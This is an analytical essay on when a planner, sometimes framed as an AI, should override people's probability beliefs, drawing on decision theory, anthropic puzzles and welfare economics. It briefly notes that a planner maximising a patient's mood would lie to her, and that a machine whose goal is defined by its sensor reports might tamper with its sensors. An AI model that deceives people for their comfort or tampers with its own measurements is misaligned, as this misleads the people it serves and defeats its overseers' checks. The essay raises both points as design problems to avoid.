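If hope is valuable, one can ask which beliefs would be best for a person to have. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, define a person's well-being as her average happiness over time, where happiness at each moment includes what she expects in the future. In a case with two periods, and leaving out discounting, this is

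W = ½ Σ P(s) × U(A(s)) + ½ Σ Q(s) × U(A(s)).

P is her own probability function, Q is the true one, and A is the act she chooses because she believes P. The first sum is what she looks forward to and the second is what she gets on average. Optimal expectations are the P that maximizes W.

Brunnermeier and Parker show that the best P is usually too optimistic. Suppose that overstating the probability of a good outcome by e gives a person 5e more utility from hope but takes away 50e² through worse decisions. Overstating it by 0.01 adds 0.05 and takes away only 0.005. The loss starts small because a slight change to the best decision does hardly any harm, but it grows faster than the gain. The best overstatement is therefore 0.05, and at 0.1 the loss equals the gain.

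They argue that the usual case for accurate beliefs, that such beliefs lead to the best results, is correct only if expectations don't affect present happiness. They also point to experiments in which people report optimistic probabilities, particularly when nothing depends on the answer. This fits the theory, although people might also take more care when the stakes are higher.

Optimal beliefs can differ even between identical people. In one example, an investment does well with probability 0.75. In equilibrium, 78% of investors put this probability at 0.82 and buy, while the other 22% put it at 0.38 and bet against the investment. Both beliefs give the same well-being. A planner that corrected everyone's belief to 0.75 would lower W for all of them, at least at those prices.

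Brunnermeier and Parker present this as a theory of how people come to have the beliefs they do, through processes they aren't aware of. It would be a dangerous goal for a planner. The patient under Plan A makes no decisions that her belief could spoil, so her score is 3 + 5p, which is highest when she is certain of recovery. A planner that maximised this score would tell her she was sure to recover, for a total of 8. If lying is cheap and medicine is expensive, it will put its effort into lying. (Even the lie assumes that there is a correct thing to expect, which is less clear for someone who is about to be copied.)

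### Does false comfort count?

Caplin and Leahy's doctor counts hope in full whether or not it is justified, and so does W. The argument for this is that a hopeful week feels just as good when the odds are poor. Edmund Howe, who writes about the ethics of psychiatry, gives the example of patients with early memory loss who believe it is normal ageing. They may have a better quality of life for a time because they worry less about developing Alzheimer's disease.

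The argument against is that the patient is cheerful because she wants to recover and thinks she probably will. If she later learns that her chance was only ever 0.3, she may feel that she was happy about nothing, as Fred might feel about his walk home with an empty box. But she may also be grateful for those weeks.

Harsanyi's test is what she would prefer if she knew all the relevant facts. It is hard to apply here because learning those facts would take away the hope in question. She could only judge what the hope was worth to a less informed version of herself, and two well-informed people might disagree about that. False hope can also do practical harm, such as leading her to put off a will or a last visit to a friend. A planner should count these effects like any other outcomes, however it values the hope.

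Many people also want to know the truth for its own sake, apart from wanting to feel hopeful. A successful deception frustrates that wish even if the person never feels worse. Suppose a false belief about her health is bad for the patient by an amount d, even if she never finds out. A planner that measured only her mood would leave out d. With d included, Plan A is worth 7 − d, and Plan B is better whenever d is more than 1.

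Wanting to know the truth also differs from wanting not to be deceived. Someone who wants to know will object to Plan A however she came by her belief, while someone who minds only deception might accept the planner's silence but not a lie that made her certain of what she had hoped. Silence isn't neutral, though. *Information Greenhouse* points out that doctors' disclosure rules influence patients' decisions every day, even when nobody designed them to.

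A planner can learn about these wishes by asking before there is any news to hide. Howe thinks that patients who understand the benefits and risks of not knowing may choose not to hear whether their memory seems impaired. If a doctor agrees to this in advance and keeps quiet about good results too, silence no longer reveals the result. In the operation example, the patient who would rather not know then gets 0.5 instead of 0.25. But her agreement covers only the doctor's silence. The patient in Plan A, who thinks her chance is 0.8, might answer the same question differently if she knew how wrong she could be.

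## When there is no correct probability to put in

A patient who thinks she has a 0.8 chance of recovery is wrong if the true chance is 0.3. A planner may be unsure whether to correct her, but it knows the correct number is 0.3. Now suppose a machine is about to copy her. One copy will wake up in a red room and the other in a green room, and she asks which colour she should expect to see. The planner can know everything about the machine and the rooms and still not know what to tell her, because people disagree about whether her question has an answer.

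### Winning the lottery by copying

In *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009), Yudkowsky imagined a person who is a computer program, so a computer can pause, copy and restart her. If one of her future selves will see red and another will see green, it seems she should expect each colour with probability 1/2. He then asked whether a larger number of copies should count for more, and supposed for the sake of argument that three copies have three times as much experience as one.

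In that case, she can win the lottery. She buys a ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance and pauses herself before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of her, runs them for ten seconds so that each sees the good news, and merges them into one. If it loses, the computer just restarts her. During those ten seconds, winning has a weight of a trillion times a billionth, or 1,000, and losing about 1. She should therefore be about 99.9% sure that she will see a win. She won't feel the merger, so she should also expect to still have won afterwards.

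Yudkowsky didn't like any of the ways out. One is to accept that a little computing power lets people steer their own future experience, although nobody else could notice. Another, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to him, is that she should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. But if she has won after five seconds, she will almost certainly still have won after fifteen, so the rules of probability give her a 99.9% chance of having won at both times.

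Another way out is to say that extra copies add no weight, but Yudkowsky thought the trick might still work if each copy saw a slightly different scene and forgot the difference before the merger. One can also deny that she has a personal future, so that it makes no sense for her to expect to be herself in five seconds rather than someone else. He couldn't accept this either, because he didn't believe that a selfish person could happily jump off a cliff, reasoning that somebody else would hit the ground. Quantum mechanics avoids the problem because splitting and merging quantum branches doesn't change their total weight, but he saw no way to get a similar rule for copying programs.

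Suppose the copying costs $100 and she cares only about what she will experience. A planner should pay for it if it gives weight to copies, and otherwise save the money. Fred could open box B to find out whether the planner was right, but here both planners agree about everything that anyone could observe. Whether the ticket wins or loses, there will be someone who remembers that result.

### Goals that depend on anticipation

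Wei Dai replied in a comment on the post that anticipation is an evolutionary adaptation that will become harmful once people can copy and merge minds. He preferred "updateless" decision theory, in which a person chooses a plan covering every situation she might be in by comparing the results across possible worlds. She doesn't need a probability that she is a particular copy or will see a particular thing next.

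He also explained why people can't simply switch to it. Many of their preferences are about what they expect to experience, and there is no obvious way to translate these into preferences about whole worlds. Suppose someone faces torture in an hour. Should she make as many copies of herself as she can who won't be tortured? If she makes 99 and gives herself and each copy equal weight, her probability of experiencing the torture falls from 1 to 0.01, but the same amount of torture takes place. Twelve years later, Wei Dai wrote that he wasn't aware of any significant progress on the problem.

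Nesov gave a similar diagnosis. People represent a large part of their preferences through the idea of "my future experience", which works as long as the future contains only one person it could refer to. When there are several, he thought, people have no clear preference, rather than merely assigning value to the wrong one. A planner therefore can't delete anticipation like an ordinary false belief without also deleting many of the person's goals. The planner also has no true probability to put in here, whereas in the earlier cases of hope and dread it had one to use alongside the patient's feelings.

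Wei Dai offered an example in which anticipation seems to give the wrong answer. A machine will copy you and label the copies A and B at random. A can press a button and be tortured for one hour, or not press it, in which case B is tortured for two. Beforehand, you have an even chance of being either copy, so you expect half an hour of torture if A presses and one hour if A doesn't, and you want A to press. But once A knows that she is A, she expects an hour if she presses and nothing if she doesn't. Neither you nor A is wrong about the facts. Wei Dai concluded that A should press, and that what she anticipates should play no part in the decision. One commenter replied that the example shows only that it would have been wise to commit to pressing, as part of a bargain between copies, and not that A must care about B.

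Yudkowsky objected to updateless decision theory because it specifies what people should do but not what they will see next. A man could resolve to count only the lottery winners among his future selves as himself. The next morning he would still see that he had lost and wonder why. This is a strong reason to think anticipation isn't purely a matter of choice. But it doesn't provide a rule for counting copies, because a disappointed loser is consistent with every rule.

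One can also infer what a person anticipates from his choices. *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* works out which trades in chocolate bars a person would make, given a probability of winning and a degree of concern for copies. He wouldn't give up a bar now to give one copy two bars after a win, because the win is so unlikely and the copy is only one of a trillion. What he seems to anticipate therefore depends partly on how much he cares about copies, so a planner that changes one has to know about the other.

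### A ticket at each awakening

This is easier to calculate in a case without a copying machine. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) adds a bet to the philosophical puzzle of Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, she can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should she be willing to pay for it?

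Philosophers disagree about the probability of tails when she wakes. "Halfers" say it is 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always knew that she would wake up. "Thirders" give heads a probability of 1/3 and tails 2/3, because she might be in any of three awakenings and two of them follow tails. Records can't settle this. In 100 experiments there will be about 50 awakenings after heads and 100 after tails, so a person who always guesses tails will be right in about two thirds of the awakenings but only about half of the experiments. Armstrong argues that the usual ways of justifying a probability don't work here, because they don't determine whether to count awakenings or experiments.

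Let x be the price of a ticket in pounds. If Beauty is a thirder who cares only about the ticket in front of her, its expected utility is

2/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x = 2/3 − x.

If she is a halfer who cares about her total winnings, she has to count two tickets after tails, since she will make the same decision both times. The expected utility of buying is then

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2.

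Both are positive when the price is below 2/3, and the second is 1.5 times the first. This is Karni's transformation again. Going from the thirder to the halfer halves the odds of tails and doubles the stakes if the coin lands tails, so we could not tell the two apart by offering this ticket at any price.

The other two combinations give different prices:

| | Cares about the ticket in front of her | Cares about total winnings |
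|---|---|---|
| Probability of tails is 2/3 | pays up to 2/3 | pays up to 4/5 |
| Probability of tails is 1/2 | pays up to 1/2 | pays up to 2/3 |

Suppose Beauty is a thirder who cares about the ticket in front of her, and a halfer planner chooses for her. The planner replaces her 2/3 with 1/2 and keeps her concern for that ticket, which leaves the second awakening out of the calculation, so it won't pay more than 50p. If tickets cost 60p, it refuses them, although always buying them would earn her an average of 10p per experiment. A thirder planner who chooses for a halfer makes the opposite mistake. It counts the second awakening twice and will pay up to 80p, so if tickets cost 75p, it buys them and she loses an average of 12.5p per experiment.

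In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2017) examines whether average earnings can prove the thirders right, or more generally settle what to believe about who one is or what time it is. He shows that in "additive" games, where the payoffs from separate awakenings add up, a thirder always maximises the payout she could have expected beforehand, while a halfer sometimes doesn't, provided both consider only what their present choice causes. The result doesn't apply to the halfer in the table who pays 2/3, because she takes into account that she will choose the same way twice. Conitzer doesn't think his result necessarily settles which belief is correct, and he warns that people can end up with strange bets for reasons unrelated to their beliefs.

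Armstrong avoids the dispute by using only the coin's probability of 1/2 and asking what Beauty cares about. If she thinks of her two awakenings as two people and cares about their average winnings, she should pay up to 1/2. If she also includes n other people in the average, the coin's probability is still 1/2, but her highest price rises to (2 + 2n)/(4 + 3n), which is about 0.65 with ten other people and approaches 2/3 as n grows.

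Even "I care only about myself" can mean two things. In another version, the researchers create people instead of waking them. Heads produces either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, with equal probability, and tails produces both. They have identical minds, and each gets the offer of a ticket. If Sleeping Beauty cares only about one physical person, a loss to Snow White in a world without Sleeping Beauty doesn't count, so the ticket's expected utility is

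1/4 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x),

and she should pay up to 2/3. If she cares about whoever has her mind when only one of them exists, every loss after heads counts and she should pay up to 1/2. A planner told to preserve her selfishness would have to find out which kind she has, and she may never have had a reason to decide.

Replacing money with pleasures doesn't remove the dependence on values. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, lets Beauty choose at each awakening between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a chocolate if a random number generator gives a "yes", which it does with probability p. If two chocolates that she forgets are twice as good as one, she is indifferent when p is 1/3. If a second identical chocolate adds nothing, she compares her chances of getting at least one:

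1/2 = 1/2 × p + 1/2 × [1 − (1 − p)²].

The solution is about 0.382. Her "probability of heads" therefore depends on what she thinks a repeated experience is worth. Matolcsi declines to give a probability for questions like this and asks what the bet is. He still finds probabilities useful for questions such as whether it will rain, where nobody disputes how many people the rain will affect.

### Probability as a degree of caring

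Ordinary forecasts raise a milder version of the problem, because evidence can revise a probability but can't supply the one a person starts with. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Wei Dai treated probabilities as weights on possible worlds, meaning complete histories of everything. He asked what those weights could mean before a person has seen any evidence. If only one world is real, we know nothing about the process that made it real, so we can't say how likely each world was. If all of them are real and the weights are our chances of being in each one, there seems to be no reason to favour any world, but they can't all have equal weight. Perhaps some worlds are more real than others, but the choice of which ones seems arbitrary too.

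A common suggestion is to give more weight to worlds that a shorter computer program could produce. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Matolcsi points out that someone could design a language in which the program for a world with Bigfoot in the next room is very short.

Wei Dai leaned towards a different view, in which all possible worlds are real and the probability of a world is how much the person cares about it. Expected utility already multiplies probabilities by utilities, and a commenter noticed that the view resembles Nesov's use of two probability functions. Arbitrary weights are less troubling on this view because people can have arbitrary values. Wei Dai acknowledged that the view adds another hard problem to the many that already exist about values. Some defenders of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics similarly treat quantum probabilities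 as measures of how much a person should care about each future branch.

Fred still gets his diamond on this view. The planner has seen that the diamond is in box B, so nothing it does can affect the worlds in which the diamond is in box A, however much Fred cares about them. But in the flood case, the planner's evidence leaves both a flood and a dry year possible. If Ana's starting weights measure how much she cares about each, the planner should update them on the river gauge's warning instead of replacing them. It could still correct her if she had drawn the wrong conclusion from her evidence, since that would be a reasoning error.

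The main objection in the comments was that this makes belief a matter of taste. A creationist and an atheist would differ only in which worlds they care about. And why wouldn't everyone choose a "wishful thinking" prior, which gives all the weight to worlds where things turn out as they want?

Wei Dai answered that people don't choose their priors, just as they don't choose to give everything infinite utility, and that they care about worlds where things go badly and want to improve them. He asked the commenter whether he would put all his money into lottery tickets if he were given a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If not, Wei Dai suggested, perhaps he already cares more about worlds with simple laws. The commenter called this a good point, but added that he had tried wishing for things when he was younger and it hadn't worked, which seemed to be evidence about the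 world he lived in.

Wei Dai's question doesn't distinguish caring from believing. Someone who thinks that only one world is real, and that it has simple laws, will also leave the lottery tickets alone. The caring view also doesn't easily explain why assigning a 50% probability to Bigfoot being in the next room seems like a mistake and not a matter of taste, like preferring vanilla ice cream. Wei Dai himself hadn't entirely given up on an objective measure, because some parts of mathematics seem easier to reach than others for any kind of mind. If there is such a measure, a planner could in principle have the right starting weights, but nobody has shown how to find them.

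### Goals whose concepts fail

Sometimes the planner has a better theory of the world, and the person's goal makes no sense in it. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis (an "ontology" is a model of what exists). His example is a machine that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping part of a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms aren't clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all.

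Belief substitution then fails at the first step, because calculating Σ Q(s) × U(A(s)) requires a utility for each outcome in the planner's own model, and U covers only the outcomes in the old one. Someone has to translate the goal into the planner's model before better probabilities can help.

De Blanc's translation method matches each state in the new model with one or more states in the old one. He demonstrated it with an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

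The method looks for a translation in each direction that makes the two models agree as closely as possible about what each action does and what the agent will see. In the best result from ten runs of his search program, the ends and the places next to them matched their old counterparts. The new middle place matched each of the two old inner places with a probability of about one half. A new state gets the average utility of the old states it matches, so the right-hand end keeps its utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, as one would expect. If the old places had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

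De Blanc's method is a small success. He called it ad hoc and too slow for large models, and it assumes that the agent's senses and actions stay the same. He also considered defining goals by what an agent's sensors report, since the possible reports don't change when the model does. He rejected this because people who build a machine want it to change the world, and a machine with a goal about its sensor reports might tamper with its sensors instead.

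People have ontological crises too. The entry *Ontological crisis* on the forum LessWrong gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild a set of preferences. Many such changes cause little trouble, as when people learned that human bodies are made of atoms and went on loving their families. But suppose a woman tends her grandmother's grave because she thinks her grandmother's spirit is watching. If she learned that there are no spirits, she might stop, carry on out of love, or decide that she can honour her grandmother without anyone watching. The planner can't work out from its better theory which she would choose. The concept of "what I will experience" may also have no clear translation into a world where minds can be copied.

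De Blanc suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. Such studies would show what people usually do, but someone would still have to decide whether a planner should do the same.

### Values that grew around a false belief

In a comment on Yudkowsky's proposal for extrapolating what people want, Loynd (2007) raised the broader worry that most human goals contain further beliefs. Suppose a man studies law because he thinks it will make his father proud, and he wants his father's approval because he thinks his father is a good judge of how to live. A planner that disagrees with both beliefs could take away his reason for studying law and then his reason for wanting to please his father.

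Loynd argued that if the planner keeps going, it will eventually reach raw biological drives, which animals have too. People love each other for their hopes, memories and opinions, including the mistaken ones, rather than for those drives. When someone dies, their family grieves even if an identical twin survives with the same drives. Loynd concluded that an AI needs a sharp line between beliefs to replace and beliefs to keep, and that simple examples don't show that such a line exists in general.

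A commenter called Roko made a related claim about people whose whole identity rests on a delusion. His example was the creator of Time Cube, a website about an eccentric theory of time. Roko thought the man's values were probably so entangled with his false beliefs that there was no unique correct way to extrapolate what he would want without them. Another commenter warned that this was a common-sense guess about a process nobody yet knew how to specify, and Roko agreed that he should be much less certain. He also thought that people can only do their best, and that his own mind definitely had some values that didn't depend on beliefs.

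The problem can arise even when nobody is deluded. A churchgoer, for example, might have spent twenty years organising charity bazaars because he thinks God wants him to. If he stopped believing in God, he might discover that he cares about the people he was helping, or decide that he had never liked bazaars and buy a boat. The outcome could depend on whether he talked first to a friend from the charity or to a friend who sails. Both versions of him would know the relevant facts and reason carefully, so a planner with £1,000 of his money to spend couldn't use Harsanyi's definition of true preferences to choose between them.

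After learning the truth, such a person could go on organising bazaars, but he could no longer do it to please God, which was what he wanted. Some commenters doubted that he would lose anything, because they thought he would still have every option he had before.

A planner can still arrange treatment for pneumonia without deciding between the two versions of him, because both would want it. For the £1,000, one commenter suggested that an AI might spend most of its time helping people sort out their ideas before it proposed any solutions. The churchgoer could then work out for himself what he cares about. But the AI would have to choose what to bring up first, and that choice could determine whether the money goes to the charity or the boat.

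## What happens when people keep acting on their own beliefs

Even a planner that has good probabilities and knows what someone wants rarely carries out a whole plan by itself. It hands over a box, a prescription or a benefit cheque, and the person decides what to do with it. Unless her beliefs have changed, she acts on her old probabilities, as Fred does if he swaps box B for box A on the way home.

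### A plan in two steps

Harsanyi's patient Ron has pneumonia and doesn't believe that medicine A works. Suppose A comes either as ten days of tablets or as a single injection. The tablets give him a 0.9 chance of recovery if he finishes them and a 0.3 chance if he stops after two days. The injection gives him a 0.7 chance. Recovery has a utility of 1 for him, and finishing the tablets lowers his utility by 0.05 because of the nausea they cause.

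If the planner controlled both steps, it would choose the tablets. But Ron thinks finishing them would only raise his chance of recovery from 0.30 to 0.32, which isn't worth the nausea to him, so he stops taking them.

| | Score if Ron finishes the treatment | What Ron does | Score given what he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 | stops after two days | 0.30 |
| Injection | 0.70 | has nothing left to do | 0.70 |

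The planner should give him the injection, although it is right that the tablets are the better treatment.

To put this generally, let a be the planner's part of the plan and b the person's part. She chooses the b that maximises Σ P(s) × U(a, b, s), where a state says, for example, how her body would respond to each treatment. Call her choice b(a). The planner should then choose the a that maximises

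Σ Q(s) × U(a, b(a), s).

In belief substitution, the planner discards the person's probabilities, P, once it has worked out her utilities, U. If she keeps acting on her own beliefs, the planner needs P again to forecast what she will do. In Ron's case, the planner must also get P right, as Karni's insurers had to, because his conduct affects his chance of recovery.

The planner could also offer Ron an incentive, but some incentives depend on his beliefs too. A reward for finishing the tablets works if it is worth more than 0.03 to him, because he thinks the nausea outweighs the benefit by that amount. A fine for failing to recover is much less effective. Ron thinks finishing the tablets reduces this risk by only 0.02, so the fine would have to hurt him more than one and a half times as much as recovery is worth to him.

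### Job seekers who expect work soon

Unemployment insurance has the same structure. A government sets the benefits, and workers decide how much to save and how hard to look for a job. In *Unemployed but Optimistic*, Spinnewijn (2014) used a survey of 1,487 people in Michigan and Maryland between 1996 and 1998 to compare what job seekers expected with what happened to them.

On average, the job seekers expected to find work in another 6.8 weeks but took at least 23.0 weeks. This is a minimum because 14% still had no job at the last interview, about a year later, and Spinnewijn counted them as finding one that day. More than 80% had been too optimistic. One in ten expected to need more than three months, but half the sample did. Everyone in the sample had a partner, had been out of work for less than 15 weeks and didn't expect their old employer to take them back, so the size of the error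 might differ in other groups.

In Spinnewijn's model, a worker uses her own probabilities to decide first how much to save and then, after losing her job, how hard to search for work. The planner can't control either decision. It chooses an unemployment benefit and the tax that pays for it, and evaluates the result using the true probabilities.

The worker saves too little if she overestimates her chance of finding a job, and searches too little if she underestimates how much searching helps. Suppose an extra day of searching each week lowers her utility by 2 units and raises her chance of a job by 0.06, but she thinks it raises that chance by only 0.03. If a job is worth 50 units more to her than living on benefits, she expects to gain 1.5 units, which is less than the 2 she would give up. She therefore doesn't search the extra day, although the true gain is 3 units.

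Economists often set unemployment benefits by a rule that Martin Baily published in 1978. Under this rule, benefits should rise until the gain from insurance, G, equals the cost of weaker incentives, ε. G is the fraction by which an extra dollar is worth more to someone out of work than to someone in work. ε is the percentage rise in the probability of unemployment when benefits rise by one per cent. The rule ignores any harm that workers do themselves by saving or searching a little less, because workers with accurate beliefs have already chosen the best amounts, and small changes from those amounts do hardly any harm.

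Workers with mistaken beliefs haven't chosen the best amounts, so these small changes matter. Spinnewijn's corrected rule is

G × [1 − I × (π̂ − π)/(1 − π)] = ε × [1 − J × (π̂′ − π′)/π′].

Here π is the worker's true chance of finding a job, and π̂ is what she thinks it is. Similarly, π′ is how much extra effort raises that chance, and π̂′ is how much she thinks it does. I is larger the more benefits discourage saving, and J is larger the more she has to gain from a job. If her beliefs are correct, both brackets equal 1 and the formula reduces to the old rule.

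The first bracket implies that when workers are optimistic, the true gain from more generous benefits is smaller than G. Optimistic workers have few savings, so their spending falls sharply when they lose their jobs. This makes G large, which by itself would favor generous benefits. But generous benefits would also lead these workers to save even less, which offsets part of the gain. Spinnewijn doesn't conclude that benefits should be lower overall, since mistaken beliefs also change G and ε.

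The survey gives weaker evidence about the second bracket. People who searched twice as often found work more than three weeks sooner, but expected to find it only two weeks sooner. This suggests that they underestimated how much searching helps. But the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.08), and people who search more may differ in other ways.

The results about timing are easier to apply. Many governments cut benefits after some months to encourage people to find work. Job seekers in the survey had about a 19% chance of finding work in any month. At that rate, 29% would still be looking after six months. Someone who thinks her monthly chance is three times as high, which is roughly the error in the survey, would think she had less than a 1% chance of still looking by then. A cut after six months would therefore hardly affect how hard she searches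 now, but it would hurt her badly if she were still unemployed. Spinnewijn shows that it can be better for benefits to rise the longer someone is unemployed, as long as the correction for too little searching is fairly small. In earlier models, it was best for benefits to fall over time, or to stay constant for people who can save and borrow.

A planner that can't control everything may still do well. In a simulation based on the survey, Spinnewijn compared a planner that decided how fast job seekers spent their savings with one that left this to them and adjusted their benefits accordingly. The second planner did almost as well as the first, because it knew exactly what job seekers believed and because, in the model, months of failed applications never changed those beliefs.

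### Compulsory insurance for overconfident drivers

If people underestimate their risks, a government might make them buy insurance. *A Survey on Overconfidence, Insurance and Self-Assessment Training Programs* (Sandroni and Squintani, 2004) found broad evidence that many people underestimate their health and driving risks, and that this often leads them to buy too little insurance. In 2007, Sandroni and Squintani asked who would gain if insurance became compulsory.

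They started from a well-known model by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, in which drivers know their own risk but insurers can't observe it. Competing insurers offer two policies. One gives full cover at a high price, and high-risk drivers buy it. The other is cheap but gives so little cover that only low-risk drivers want it. A compulsory basic policy can help everyone. High-risk drivers get some of their cover more cheaply. Low-risk drivers pay more for the basic policy than their risk justifies, but high-risk drivers are now less tempted by the cheap policy, so insurers can offer more cover with it.

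Sandroni and Squintani added high-risk drivers who believe their risk is low. These drivers choose the same policy as low-risk drivers, and their accidents raise its price. When there are enough of them, the price is so high that high-risk drivers who know their risk no longer want the policy. Insurers then have no reason to limit its coverage, and low-risk drivers already buy as much as they want at that price. Compulsory insurance then always makes low-risk drivers worse off, because they pay extra and get nothing in return.

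Suppose that 50% of drivers know that their risk of an accident is 0.3, 20% have the same risk but think it is 0.1, and 30% correctly think it is 0.1. The drivers who think they are low-risk have an average risk of 0.18, so they pay 18 cents for each dollar of cover. The average over all drivers is 0.24, so a compulsory policy costs everyone 24 cents per dollar. Suppose also that each driver has $10,000, that an accident costs $7,000, and that utility is the logarithm of wealth. The table gives the guaranteed amount of wealth that would be as good as each driver's position, using the true risks:

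| | No compulsory cover | Full compulsory cover |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, and knows it | $7,900 | $8,320 |
| High risk, but thinks it is low | $7,820 | $8,320 |
| Low risk | $8,960 | $8,320 |

The overconfident drivers gain $500 and the low-risk drivers lose $640. This protects careless drivers from their own mistakes, but it also takes money from careful ones. One might still think it a good trade.

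A smaller compulsory policy would leave even the overconfident drivers worse off. With no compulsory policy, they buy about $2,260 of cover. If the government made everyone buy $2,000, they would still think they were low-risk and would add only about $330. Because they would buy so much less themselves, their total cover would barely rise, but they would pay more for it, so their position would fall to about $7,710.

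The model covers insurance for drivers' own losses, not for the harm they do to others. Sandroni and Squintani also assume that no policy can separate low-risk drivers from overconfident ones, since both make the same choices. Under that assumption, no self-funding government scheme can help some of the drivers who know their own risk without hurting others, unless it changes people's beliefs.

### Whose probabilities measure welfare?

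The table uses the true risks, but the overconfident drivers would dispute it. By their own probabilities, they are in the same position as the low-risk drivers, so full compulsory cover costs them $640. Economists call an assessment that uses people's own probabilities *ex ante*, because it takes their preferences as they are before anyone knows what will happen. An *ex post* assessment, the kind Broome discussed, keeps people's preferences among outcomes but replaces their probabilities, as belief substitution does.

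Mongin and Pivato (2018) note that one can accept both the ex ante and ex post approaches under risk, where everyone uses the same probabilities, but not under uncertainty. Hammond (1981) examined this conflict in *Ex-ante and ex-post welfare optimality under uncertainty*. He and the economist Ross Starr at first treated it as a choice between the two approaches, and Hammond preferred ex post. When Mongin (2019) asked him about this work in *Interview of Peter J. Hammond*, Hammond said that an ex post planner doesn't have to ignore people's opinions. The planner can use their attitudes to risk, if it finds these ethically acceptable, and can combine their probabilities to form its own.

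People's views in hindsight offer some support for the ex post approach. Valdés-Prieto (2008) describes a model in which optimistic young workers object to a law that makes them save for old age, but are grateful for it when they are old and recognise their mistake. Fred's delight on opening box B is similar evidence. But when the outcome is uncertain, gratitude depends partly on luck, as it did for the walker without her umbrella.

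The philosopher Mathias Risse and others have defended the ex ante approach. *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2019) explains the argument, which resembles Broome's point about the swim and the risk of cramp. Every outcome is itself an uncertain prospect. The value of a job offer, for example, depends on whether the firm survives. The ex post approach therefore overrides people's beliefs about some things and relies on their beliefs about others, with no principled way to decide which.

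This is a serious problem in principle, but a planner may not need to draw the line perfectly. If it has much better information than people do about how long it takes them to find work, but no better information about which firms will survive, it can replace their probabilities about the first and keep their probabilities about the second.

Elections and markets tend to favour the ex ante approach. Spinnewijn shows that a government that only wanted to win workers' votes would offer the same unemployment insurance as private companies, because both have to appeal to what workers believe. In his simulation, companies can't profitably offer any unemployment benefits once workers overestimate their chance of finding a job by 200%, which is about the error he found in the survey. He suggests this may help explain why governments almost everywhere provide this insurance themselves.

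A planner could also give some weight to each assessment. Measured in utility, full compulsory cover is worth −0.074 to an overconfident driver by her own probabilities and +0.062 by the true ones, so it is worth imposing on her if her own probabilities get less than about 45% of the weight. Spinnewijn says that his conclusions still hold under this kind of compromise, but the theory does not determine what the weight should be.

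### What the person may know

The planner might also be wrong, or the person might know something it doesn't. Of the drivers who say they are low-risk, 60% are right. A planner that replaced their probability of 0.1 with the average for all drivers, 0.24, would ignore the information in what they say. It should use 0.18, the average for drivers who say this. But even 0.18 is too high for the low-risk drivers and too low for the overconfident ones.

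A planner may know little about any one person. The job seekers' search effort, age, education, previous wage and other recorded facts together explained only about 9% of the variation in how long they took to find work. The average of 23 weeks is good evidence that they were too optimistic as a group, but it gives a planner little reason to doubt a woman who expects to start work next week because a friend has promised her a job.

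Later research supports both points. In 2021 Andreas Mueller, Spinnewijn and Giorgio Topa reported that job seekers were too optimistic, especially the long-term unemployed, and didn't lower their expectations as they remained out of work. But their beliefs still strongly predicted who would find a job. A planner that discarded those beliefs would correct the shared bias but lose information about how people's prospects differ. It would do better to treat a person's stated probability as evidence and adjust it for the usual bias.

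Sandroni and Squintani suggest a remedy that doesn't require the planner to know who is mistaken. Drivers who take a voluntary course that helps them assess their own skill pay less for insurance. The discount attracts both low-risk and overconfident drivers, though none of them thinks their own opinion needs correcting. If half of the overconfident drivers discover their true risk, the average risk of the drivers who still think they are low-risk falls from 0.18 to 0.15, and the price of their insurance falls with it. The low-risk drivers gain without changing their minds, and the high-risk drivers who already knew their risk lose nothing. This depends on the course being cheap and effective.

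A planner that expects people to resist may try to take over their part of the plan, for example by sending a nurse to make sure that Ron finishes his tablets. But suppose the diagnosis might be wrong, in which case finishing the tablets would score only 0.1, while the injection would still score 0.7. If the diagnosis is right with probability r, the supervised tablets score 0.85r + 0.1(1 − r), which is more than 0.7 only when r is above 0.8. A planner that has allowed for its own mistakes will already have included this in Q, but one that is as overconfident as the drivers will send the nurse. If the diagnosis is wrong and there is no nurse, Ron gives up on the tablets and scores 0.3 instead of 0.1, so his stubbornness protects him from some of the planner's mistakes.

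### When people agree for opposite reasons

Mongin argued in 1997 that a planner can't always rely on what everyone involved wants. In his example, the government is considering a bridge between an island and the mainland, and nobody knows which way most of the traffic will go. The islanders want and expect it to flow to the mainland, while the mainlanders want and expect it to flow to the island, so both groups favor the bridge.

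Suppose each side gains 2 if the traffic goes the way it wants and loses 3 otherwise, and each gives its preferred direction a probability of 0.8. Each side then expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 from the bridge, so everyone is in favour. But one side will gain 2 and the other will lose 3, whichever way the traffic goes. Mongin called this "spurious unanimity". The two sides disagree about both what is likely and what is good, and the disagreements cancel out.

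Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler gave a starker example in 2004. Two men agree to fight a duel because each is confident that he will win. If each thinks he has a 0.9 chance of winning, and winning is worth 1 and dying −5, each expects to gain 0.4. They can't both be right, and their combined utility is −4 whoever wins.

Their solution was to respect a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees about the probabilities it depends on. They proved that if everyone, including society, maximises expected utility, this condition requires society's probabilities to be a weighted average of people's probabilities. The condition rules out the duel and the bridge, but Mongin and Pivato found a case in which it goes wrong.

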